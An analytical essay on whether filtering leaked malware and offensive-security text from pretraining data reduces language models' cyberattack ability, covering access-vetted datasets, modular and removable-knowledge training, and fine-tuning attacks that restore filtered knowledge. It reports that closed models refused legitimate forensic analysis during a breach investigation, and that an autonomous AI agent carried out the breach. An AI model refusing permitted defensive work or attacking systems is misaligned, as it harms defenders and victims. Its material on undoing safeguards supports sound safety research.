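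MalwareBazaar, which abuse.ch runs, is more open. Users need a personal key, and abuse.ch's *Community First* explains that they can sign up with an existing X, LinkedIn, Google or GitHub account. Having such an account doesn't establish that someone is an analyst. People who want more than 2,000 samples a day through the key need a valid reason, and abuse.ch may charge commercial users. An earlier version of its terms let anyone use the data commercially for free.

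VirusShare admits people by invitation. Applicants send an e-mail, a person reviews it, and the site can withdraw access at any time. Its intended users include "the morbidly curious", so applicants evidently don't need a job in security. *Malware Zoo* describes a private collection that the Technical University of Munich keeps for its students and partner organisations. Others have to ask for access. Antivirus companies also exchange samples under private agreements, so outsiders can't easily judge how carefully they check new members.

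The best-known kind of leak harms the person who uploads a file. *How to Share Malware Samples With Other Researchers* warns that uploading a sample to a shared site gives other people access to it. Some of the LockBit samples that Kaspersky studied contained victims' credentials, so a clinic that uploaded such a file might reveal its own password.

There seem to be no public counts of criminals who took malware from these collections. A thief has limited use for a finished ransomware program, because its ransom note directs the victim to the original gang. Source code and builders are easier to reuse, so a collection of them would need stricter checks than MalwareBazaar's.

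### Disarmed files and lists of features

SOREL-20M, a dataset from the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs, covers 20 million files. Infosec Institute's *Top 7 malware sample databases and datasets for research and training* reports that 10 million of them are malware samples that the dataset's makers disabled. The older EMBER dataset lists features of each file, such as its size and the system functions it uses, without including the programs themselves. These features are enough to train a malware detector.

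Disabling a program protects people who might run it by accident, but a language model could still learn from any instructions left in the file. A skilled person could probably also re-enable the program.

EMBER's approach is more useful for text. A threat-intelligence report similarly describes what a piece of malware does without including all of its code. A narrow filter already keeps these reports, so analysts would need special access only for work that requires the malware itself.

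### A training corpus with an entrance check

*CyberSecurity-100B* is a 2026 collection of security writing for continued pretraining, made by a team linked to Fudan University. It includes exploit write-ups, proofs of concept, malware analyses and detection rules. Applicants for access must give an institutional e-mail address and an affiliation, and agree to use the data only for lawful academic, educational or defensive purposes. The team rejects personal addresses and usually decides within two working days. The terms prohibit commercial use, although they cite Apache 2.0, a licence that normally allows it.

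Despite its name, the corpus contains about 4.4 billion English tokens and 46.4 million Chinese ones. Even the Chinese figure seems too high, because it equals the sum of three versions selected at different thresholds, and the loosest version, with 38.2 million tokens, should already include the other two.

The team used keywords and a simple classifier to select the documents from existing web collections, and notes that the information was already public. The entrance check therefore protects only the selection. Having the selection would save an attacker some work, but others have published similar collections without such a check. Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) released security datasets under open licences in *Primus*, and *RedSage* (2026) reports that the pretraining part of *Primus* contains 2.75 billion tokens.

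Vetting applicants for access to the narrowly filtered material could do more good if the developer's copy were hard to find elsewhere. Few leaks are hard to find, because criminals and researchers have already copied the famous ones. Private reports of unpatched flaws would be, but a developer shouldn't offer those to applicants.

### Refusals during the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company first tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events using leading models through commercial services, but safety guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running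 the model locally also kept the attacker's data, including stolen credentials, inside the company.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) says that a later Hugging Face report named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had "refused a large part of that work". By then OpenAI had acknowledged that its own models carried out the attack during a test. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* adds that the guardrails had mistaken reverse engineering for an attempt to exploit something.

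Hugging Face's account supports the view that refusals caused the trouble, since it describes blocked requests rather than wrong or ignorant answers. Fable's design also supports this view. Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* reports that Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted cyber-capable system, with added classifiers for cybersecurity and other sensitive subjects. Fable therefore presumably had the same knowledge of malware as Mythos.

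Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, so it has some interest in this story, but others report similar trouble. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, published in The Batch, describes another team whose experience with closed models resembled Hugging Face's. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. Sacks was arguing against limits on American models, so his claim needs independent support.

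The incident is therefore poor evidence against filtering. A training filter doesn't inspect requests, so it couldn't have blocked the log. It might even help investigators if removing the most dangerous material made a developer willing to loosen the guardrails. But a narrow filter leaves most of a strong model's hacking ability in place, so the developer would probably loosen them only a little.

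GLM-5.2's success doesn't show that a filtered model would have handled the same log. Nobody seems to have tried one on it, and GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open model before Kimi K3.

### A separate model for approved users

A developer could train one model on filtered data for the public and another on unfiltered data for approved analysts. The second model would require another complete training run, which for Beam would take about 3.2 million processor-hours.

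Continuing to train the filtered model on security text would cost far less. Yu and colleagues trained an ordinary model of eight billion parameters on 2.75 billion tokens of such text, about 1/8,700 of the length of Beam's corpus, and its combined score on public security benchmarks rose by 15.88%. The result doesn't show how much a larger model would gain, or whether adding leaked malware to ordinary security writing would help.

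Anthropic needs only one model for Mythos and Fable, because the two versions differ in their classifiers. This arrangement works only while the company controls the servers. Approved users of a restricted model on those servers would have to send their evidence there, which Hugging Face was glad to avoid. If they received the weights instead, one careless or dishonest user could leak them. Fortra vets buyers of Cobalt Strike, but criminals still obtained copies.

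### Giving the file to an ordinary model

The analyst could also put the removed document into the model's input, either by hand or through a search tool. This needs no further training. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, the 12,000-token report on the clinics' ransomware would add about 12 cents to each question. A leaked program of 500,000 tokens would add $5 and would fit within Fable's one-million-token limit.

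Hugging Face worked in roughly this way with its log. The method works only if the analyst has the right file and the model doesn't refuse to read it. An analyst who doesn't recognise that a sample resembles an old leak would need the search tool to find the connection. How much a filtered model can learn from a document in its prompt is a separate question that matters for both attackers and analysts.

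### Training knowledge into removable parts

*Gradient Routing* (2024) proposed restricting which weights a batch of text can adjust, so that text on a chosen subject changes only a designated part of the model, which the developer can later delete. Once that part has specialised, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to change it too, an effect called absorption. A document that the detector missed therefore does less damage than it would under filtering.

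In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter version on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Training on biology articles adjusted only certain neurons and attention heads, which were switched off while the model learned from articles labelled as general. After training, the researchers set those neurons and heads to zero.

The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. An attacker would have needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the lost knowledge, compared with 13 million after RMU, a common unlearning method. The attacker would have needed 85 million after a filter that removed only biology, and 92 million after a stricter filter that also removed related subjects.

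Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) came closer to a cyber filter in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They added four small modules to each layer of an 800-million-parameter model, one each for virology, nuclear physics, the programming language Lisp and cybersecurity. A label on each batch determined which module was active. Switching a module on or off then gave different versions of the same model.

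One training run produced five versions of the model, while filtering would have needed five runs. The results were close to filtering's, and remained so in separate tests on models of up to five billion parameters. When the researchers removed half of the labels, their method did better than filtering. With the modules off, the model predicted text on the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the computing power, compared with 85% for filtering. Handling missing labels better would be valuable for leaked malware, since detectors miss many rewritten copies.

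However, the cybersecurity text consisted of academic papers, with about 40 million tokens for each subject. A few leaked builders would be a much smaller body of text and would look more like ordinary code. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps with a useful one. They also don't know how later stages of training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would affect the separation.

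In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied those later stages, starting from finished models. Many large models contain groups of small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers added eight experts to each layer, copied from the ones used more for hazardous text than for general text. They trained the copies on hazardous text and the originals on general text, so that the router learned to send each kind to its own experts. They then deleted the new experts and used a light form of RMU to remove the hazardous knowledge that remained elsewhere in the model. Restoring the deleted experts produced the version for approved users.

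The table shows their results on the cybersecurity questions from WMDP, where guessing scores 25%. Every version had received the same further training on ordinary instructions.

| Model | Original | For approved users | For the public | Original after RMU alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 55.3% | 50.3% | 27.3% | 40.6% |
| Intern-S2 | 59.1% | 55.8% | 29.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 51.1% | 45.1% | 34.0% | 35.7% |

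The public versions lost most of the tested knowledge, and their scores on MMLU, a broad exam, were at most 1.6 points below the original's. The approved users' versions scored three to six points below the original on the security test, so analysts would also get a somewhat weaker model. For Gemma 4, RMU alone did nearly as well. The further training used general text, not material on attacks, so the table doesn't show how well the public versions would resist deliberate attempts to restore the knowledge.

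For a narrow filter, removable parts might be most useful for measuring how much the filtered material adds to a model's abilities. A developer who trained a module on leaked malware could test the model with the module on and off, each time with and without the leaked files at hand. This would approximate the experiment proposed earlier without training a second model. If the module made little difference, the developer would have little reason to vet people for access to it.

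### Who would fail the checks

Suppose the clinics' analyst is self-employed and uses a free e-mail account. The table shows how the published rules apply to her, to a student and to a criminal who has stolen a university mailbox.

| Applicant | CyberSecurity-100B | MalwareBazaar | VirusShare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed analyst | No | Yes, but may have to pay | Reviewer decides |
| University student | Yes | Yes | Reviewer decides |
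| Criminal with a stolen mailbox | Probably | Yes | Reviewer decides |

CyberSecurity-100B's check would reject the analyst on two grounds, her address and her commercial purpose, but might well admit the criminal. Other academic rules are stricter. *Requesting Our Dataset*, the access page for a collection of Android malware, requires applications to come from a faculty member or someone else in a permanent post. That makes a stolen student account less useful, but also excludes independent researchers and makes students depend on a supervisor.

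Small firms also face a cost problem. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a company without expensive hardware could analyse such an attack with a 27-billion-parameter model. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four small computers at moderate cost, but neither reported trying it. Willison (2026) saw the incident as the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms software security. More than 70 companies made the related argument, in a July letter quoted by CBS News, that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected their separate claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

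Defenders in poorer countries would probably face several of these obstacles at once. A subscription priced for an American company may cost more than a small hospital's whole security budget, and the hospital's only technician may use a personal e-mail address for work. A reviewer abroad may have no way to confirm that the hospital employs her.

A developer could have people review each application, as VirusShare does, and accept evidence such as published work or a reference from a client. At ten minutes each, 100,000 applications would take about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for roughly nine full-time reviewers. A large developer could afford that, but a small open-weight project couldn't. A narrow filter would reduce the number of applicants, because most analysts can do their work with the reports, tutorials and vulnerability records that stay in the training data.

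## Does removing the material remove the ability?

The clinics' analyst can put a leaked ransomware builder into the prompt of a model that never trained on it, and so can a criminal. The criminal might also train the model further on the leaked files, or find that it writes adequate ransomware without them. Filtering protects people only if these approaches fail or are too difficult or expensive. The best evidence that filtering can protect people comes from biology.

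### The biology experiment

In 2025 EleutherAI, a research organisation that trains open models, published *Deep Ignorance* with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. A revised version followed in 2026. The researchers wanted a model that knew little of the biology behind dangerous pathogens but was otherwise normal. They had a language model list about 6,000 terms from 24,453 sensitive papers. A simple program then flagged every training document containing at least two of the terms. An optional second step used a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, to return harmless flagged documents to the data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

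The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, mostly general web text followed by a smaller, more specialised set. The strong filter deleted every flagged document, or 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the specialised ones. The weak filter treated the web text the same way but used the classifier on the specialised set, deleting 4.96% of it. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text so that the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered model, which left the choice of data as the only deliberate difference.

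The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with the biology questions from the WMDP benchmark, but found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right. So they kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on both versions, and no better than chance on the harder one. Scores for general knowledge and common sense barely changed, though EleutherAI reports a slight loss of general knowledge with the strong filter.

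The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of sensitive papers. The filtered models improved but remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. The researchers also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which adjusts a finished model so that its internal processing breaks down when it handles a dangerous subject. A little fine-tuning, even on ordinary Wikipedia text, removed that protection, but the Wikipedia text taught the filtered models nothing dangerous. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as methods applied after training.

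This is strong evidence for a broad filter. The classifier approved nearly half of the specialised documents that the word list had flagged, so much of what the strong filter deleted was probably harmless biology. By contrast, the narrow cyber targets in the earlier example made up 0.001% of the corpus. EleutherAI's models lost a tenth of their data with so little damage that it concluded filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. But general exams would hardly show whether the models had lost knowledge that a virologist would need.

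### Dangerous text in the prompt

EleutherAI also tested whether a filtered model can use dangerous information that someone gives it. Another AI model wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the summary of one biology paper. A non-expert would find them hard without the summary and trivial with it. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summaries, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when both were given them.

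Models protected by circuit breaking failed to answer even when given the summary. Circuit breaking also made filtered models harder to attack in several other ways. But none of the defences, alone or combined, held up against an attack that used both fine-tuning and the summaries.

If this result applies to leaked malware, the analyst's filtered model can probably still make sense of the builder she gives it, and the filter won't stop a criminal who has the same file. However, adapting a 500,000-token program takes far more background knowledge than finding an answer in a paper's summary, so a filtered model might do worse at it.

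EleutherAI adds that anyone who can search for dangerous text can read it without a model, so the model gives them little extra help. This is true of written facts but less so of source code, because someone who can't program needs help to use it.

### The price of restoring the knowledge

EleutherAI's researchers do not consider ten thousand training steps much of an obstacle, because someone equipped to run a hundred can run thousands more for very little. They expect good training text to be scarcer than computing power, and note that building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

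Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker who already had the text could undo the biology filter for about $50. They base this on EleutherAI's statement that its attacks took 17 hours on two processors, and they assume that time covers all four fine-tuning runs. If each run took 17 hours, the cost would be $170. They also assume the attacks fully undid the filter, but EleutherAI's attacks did not quite undo it. Any ransomware affiliate could afford either sum.

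Their own experiment used models of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that biologists write as a string of letters, and these models learn by filling in hidden letters. They trained models of five sizes on about 315 billion tokens each, with and without viral proteins. They then fine-tuned each filtered model on the missing proteins until it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the computing needed in exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations). The prices assume $4 per processor-hour. Maiwald and colleagues calculated the price for the largest model, and the other prices use the same rate.

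| Parameters | To recover letter prediction | Price | To recover prediction of mutations' effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 | Under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | About $1 | Under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | About $14 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 4.8–7.1 |

Every model recovered its letter prediction within 1.4 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of its original training. Larger models needed a larger share, whereas Rathi and Radford found the opposite in medicine. If the price rose in proportion to size, restoring a model as large as Beam would cost roughly $8,000 to $13,000. That is a very rough guess from a different kind of model, but a cost in that range would deter a curious teenager more than a gang that collects million-dollar ransoms. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so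 some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

The attackers in this experiment had exactly the data that the filter had removed, and they got it for free. This is realistic for most proteins, because the sequences are public, and just as realistic for famous malware leaks. Someone who wanted to restore a model's knowledge of Babuk or Mirai could use the leaked files and wouldn't need a $200,000 dataset.

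Maiwald and colleagues also compared a narrow filter with a broad one at 650 million parameters. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives cut 4.8% of the data and raised the error on viral proteins by 0.161 nats, a standard unit of prediction error. Removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans cut 0.11% of the data and raised the error by 0.102 nats. The narrow filter had nearly two-thirds of the effect while removing about 2% as much data.

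This is encouraging for narrow filters in general. The damage was also largely confined to the families of viruses that the filter removed, so a model couldn't easily work out one family's proteins from another's. A narrow cyber filter would need the same to be true of code, so that a model that had never seen Babuk couldn't write something similar from the ordinary Linux programs it had seen.

### Recorded facts and working skills

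A biologist who wants the result of a particular virus experiment has to read it or repeat the experiment in a laboratory. If the result appears in only a few papers, a filter can remove those papers, and reasoning alone won't recover the result.

The booking program is different because it contains everything a model needs to know about the flaw. A model that has learned ordinary programming can notice the unchecked name field, send an overlong name, see the crash, change one thing and try again. Each run takes seconds and provides information that no training document contains. The agents that Wang and colleagues tested worked this way when they exploited flaws other than the one described to them.

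Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar behaviour in Z.ai's open-weight model. Given open-ended research targets, GLM-5.2 read the source code, wrote its own tools, tested access controls, and investigated odd behaviour. It didn't complete any of the targets, so being able to investigate a system doesn't guarantee a successful attack.

EleutherAI suspects that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to obey harmful requests. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. Attacking computers combines precise facts with a practised skill, so it doesn't fit neatly into either group.

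In the protein study, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered three-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, which the filter had allowed. Its score for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, where 1 is perfect. This closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model, though only 33% on a separate set of viral measurements. The model had learned how to do the task from the harmless data, and part of that skill carried over to viral proteins.

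Training EleutherAI's filtered models on Wikipedia text did not restore the ability that filtering had removed, but Wikipedia text has little to do with biology research. Programming exercises are much closer to attacking software. They teach a model to read unfamiliar code, find out why it fails and test a change, so a developer who filters out malware and then trains the model to program well may restore some of the ability the filter removed.

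Attackers use some facts that can't be worked out by reasoning, such as the factory password of a particular camera, the settings of a particular industrial controller, or the habits of a particular bank's staff. Mirai owed part of its success to a long list of factory passwords. But a narrow filter would keep few of these facts from a model, because the passwords are also in equipment manuals, and details about one victim are seldom in a training corpus.

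### The case against relying on filters

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that filtering misses the main source of the danger, which is general reasoning and the ability to write code. They say many attacks don't depend on memorised exploits, because a model can examine a system, infer a weakness and construct an attack on software that never appeared in its training data. An agent with tools can also look up whatever information it lacks. A filter has to catch everything that matters, because an attacker needs only one success.

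They also expect AI to change which victims are worth attacking. Writing a tailored exploit has usually cost more than an attacker could expect to make from a target as small as a dental clinic. An attacker whose agent tries thousands of small targets can make money even if nearly every attempt fails.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 lends some support to this view. On 14 August 2026 the company said it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the model's improvement over GLM-5.2 in coding and agent tasks entirely to further fine-tuning, without new pretraining. Filtering the pretraining data wouldn't have changed that stage. But GLM-5.2 may already have learned much about attacks in pretraining, which the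 fine-tuning then made easier to use. If so, the same fine-tuning would have achieved less with a filtered model.

Zhuo and colleagues dismiss filters in a position paper that reports no filtering experiment. Some of what they say about training hackers counts against that dismissal. They write that data on complex, real attacks is hard to obtain, that good labels need experts, and that agents still don't know how to use specialised security tools. The shortage of such data wouldn't hold back training if the data were unimportant.

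Their table of benchmark results, compiled by early February 2026, has the same implication. The best agents fixed 78.8% of the ordinary bugs in one benchmark but exploited only 12.5% of the real vulnerabilities in another. The tests differ in difficulty and newer models have improved on both kinds of test, but programming skill evidently didn't automatically make the agents good attackers. They may have lacked practice more than reading. That would fit the researchers' proposal to train agents in cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attack either works or fails.

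Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build such agents, keep them inside audited ranges, and release only models that find and repair flaws. SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, also wants to keep the dangerous abilities out of public hands, but its argument starts from what open models can already do. It found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive tasks, whereas Claude refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber test. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on cyber ability.

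SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. He was not discussing training data, but by his reasoning, a developer would have to justify releasing a model by showing that it had become worse at attacks, not just by listing the documents removed.

### Reliability, beginners and time

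A filter might still make a model less reliable at cyberattacks without removing the ability. Whether that protects anyone depends on how many times the attacker can try. Suppose an agent costs $20 per attempt and a successful attack on a small firm brings in $10,000. If a filter cuts the success rate from 4% to 2%, the cost per successful attack doubles from $500 to $1,000. The average profit per attempt falls from $380 to $180, so the attacker still has a strong reason to continue. In this case, the economic argument by Zhuo and colleagues seems right.

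A well-guarded network is another matter, because failed attempts can set off alarms. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that a failed attempt alerts the defenders, who then shut the attacker out. The chance of getting in before that happens is

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With *d* at 30%, cutting *p* from 20% to 10% lowers the attacker's chance from about 45% to 27%. Reducing a model's reliability is therefore useful even if its underlying ability survives. Reliability and ability can differ in practice, as Irregular judged GLM-5.2 less reliable than several leading closed models, though in a similar range.

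A filter would most plausibly stop beginners, who may not know how to fine-tune a model. EleutherAI hopes that its method will hold back people who lack good data, and claims resistance to tampering rather than immunity. But the protection for an open-weight model would last only until one skilled person restored the ability by fine-tuning and published the result for anyone to download.

A filter could also slow an attack that a model would otherwise recall from memory, such as a known exploit for an old mail server. The delay would matter little to an agent that can search the internet, but an agent without access might spend an hour working out the exploit.

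Filtering may be more likely to delay the ability than to prevent it. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the leading open models now trail closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A filter that added a few months to this lag would give defenders more time to use the stronger closed models on their own software. Moonshot's filtering had a modest effect of this kind on Kimi K3.1 Pro. The benefit would disappear if one comparable developer released an unfiltered model.

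### The experiment that nobody seems to have published

No published experiment seems to have removed only the narrow cyber targets from a model's training data and compared it with an otherwise identical model. Roland and colleagues came closest in one respect, by withholding academic papers on cybersecurity from models of up to five billion parameters. They measured how well the models predicted such papers, including after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of the withheld text, but never had a model attempt an attack.

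In their tests, filtering had a greater effect on larger models. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger ones learn more that is specific to a subject. The same pattern may not hold for attacks, because larger models are also better at working things out. The effect of a narrow filter on hacking could therefore shrink as models grow.

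A proper test would extend the experiment proposed for leaked malware from two models to at least four of the same size:

- one trained on all the data;
- one without the narrow targets;
- one without an equal number of randomly chosen security documents;
- one without offensive security material of any kind.

The random deletions would show whether an effect came from removing the targeted material or just from having less security writing. As in EleutherAI's experiment, the developer would replace the deleted text with other material so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. All four models would then get the same practice in programming and using tools, because the filter is useful only if its effect lasts through that practice.

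| Test | Tasks | Result that would favour the narrow filter |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised attacks | Rebuild or use attacks that the removed documents contain | Much worse than the unfiltered model |
| Novel attacks | Break into programs written after training, with newly planted flaws | Worse than the unfiltered model |
| Defence | Find and repair planted flaws, explain captured malware, write signatures | As good as the unfiltered model |
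| Recovery | Repeat both attack tests after fine-tuning | Still worse after a large amount of fine-tuning |

Testers would run the memorised attacks with and without the leaked files, as in the malware experiment. Lower scores on novel attacks would be evidence against Zhuo and colleagues, because those programs can't have appeared in the training data. If defence scores fell equally, the narrow filter would behave like a broad one.

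The recovery test should train the filtered model on the removed material to measure what a determined attacker would have to spend to restore the ability. It should also train the model on ordinary code and debugging exercises to check whether harmless training brings the ability back, as it partly did for viral proteins. Testers should record the cost at each stage, as Maiwald and colleagues did, because "recoverable" could mean $50 or $50,000.

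Testers would also need about 1,250 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 30% to 25% at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 challenges, the number Reflection used for Beam, they could reliably detect only a fall of about 25 percentage points or more. Testing each model on the same tasks would reduce the number needed somewhat, but they would need several models of each kind because training runs differ by chance.

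The tasks would also have to suit small models, which would probably fail to break out of Chrome's JavaScript engine whether or not their training data was filtered. A set of short programs with simple flaws would be more informative if the unfiltered model could exploit about half of them.

A developer publishing the cyberattack experiment should keep the removed documents and the restored models private, but could safely publish the scores, the costs and a precise definition of each category it removed. In earlier filtering experiments, EleutherAI released its models but withheld the documents its filter had removed, while Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code.
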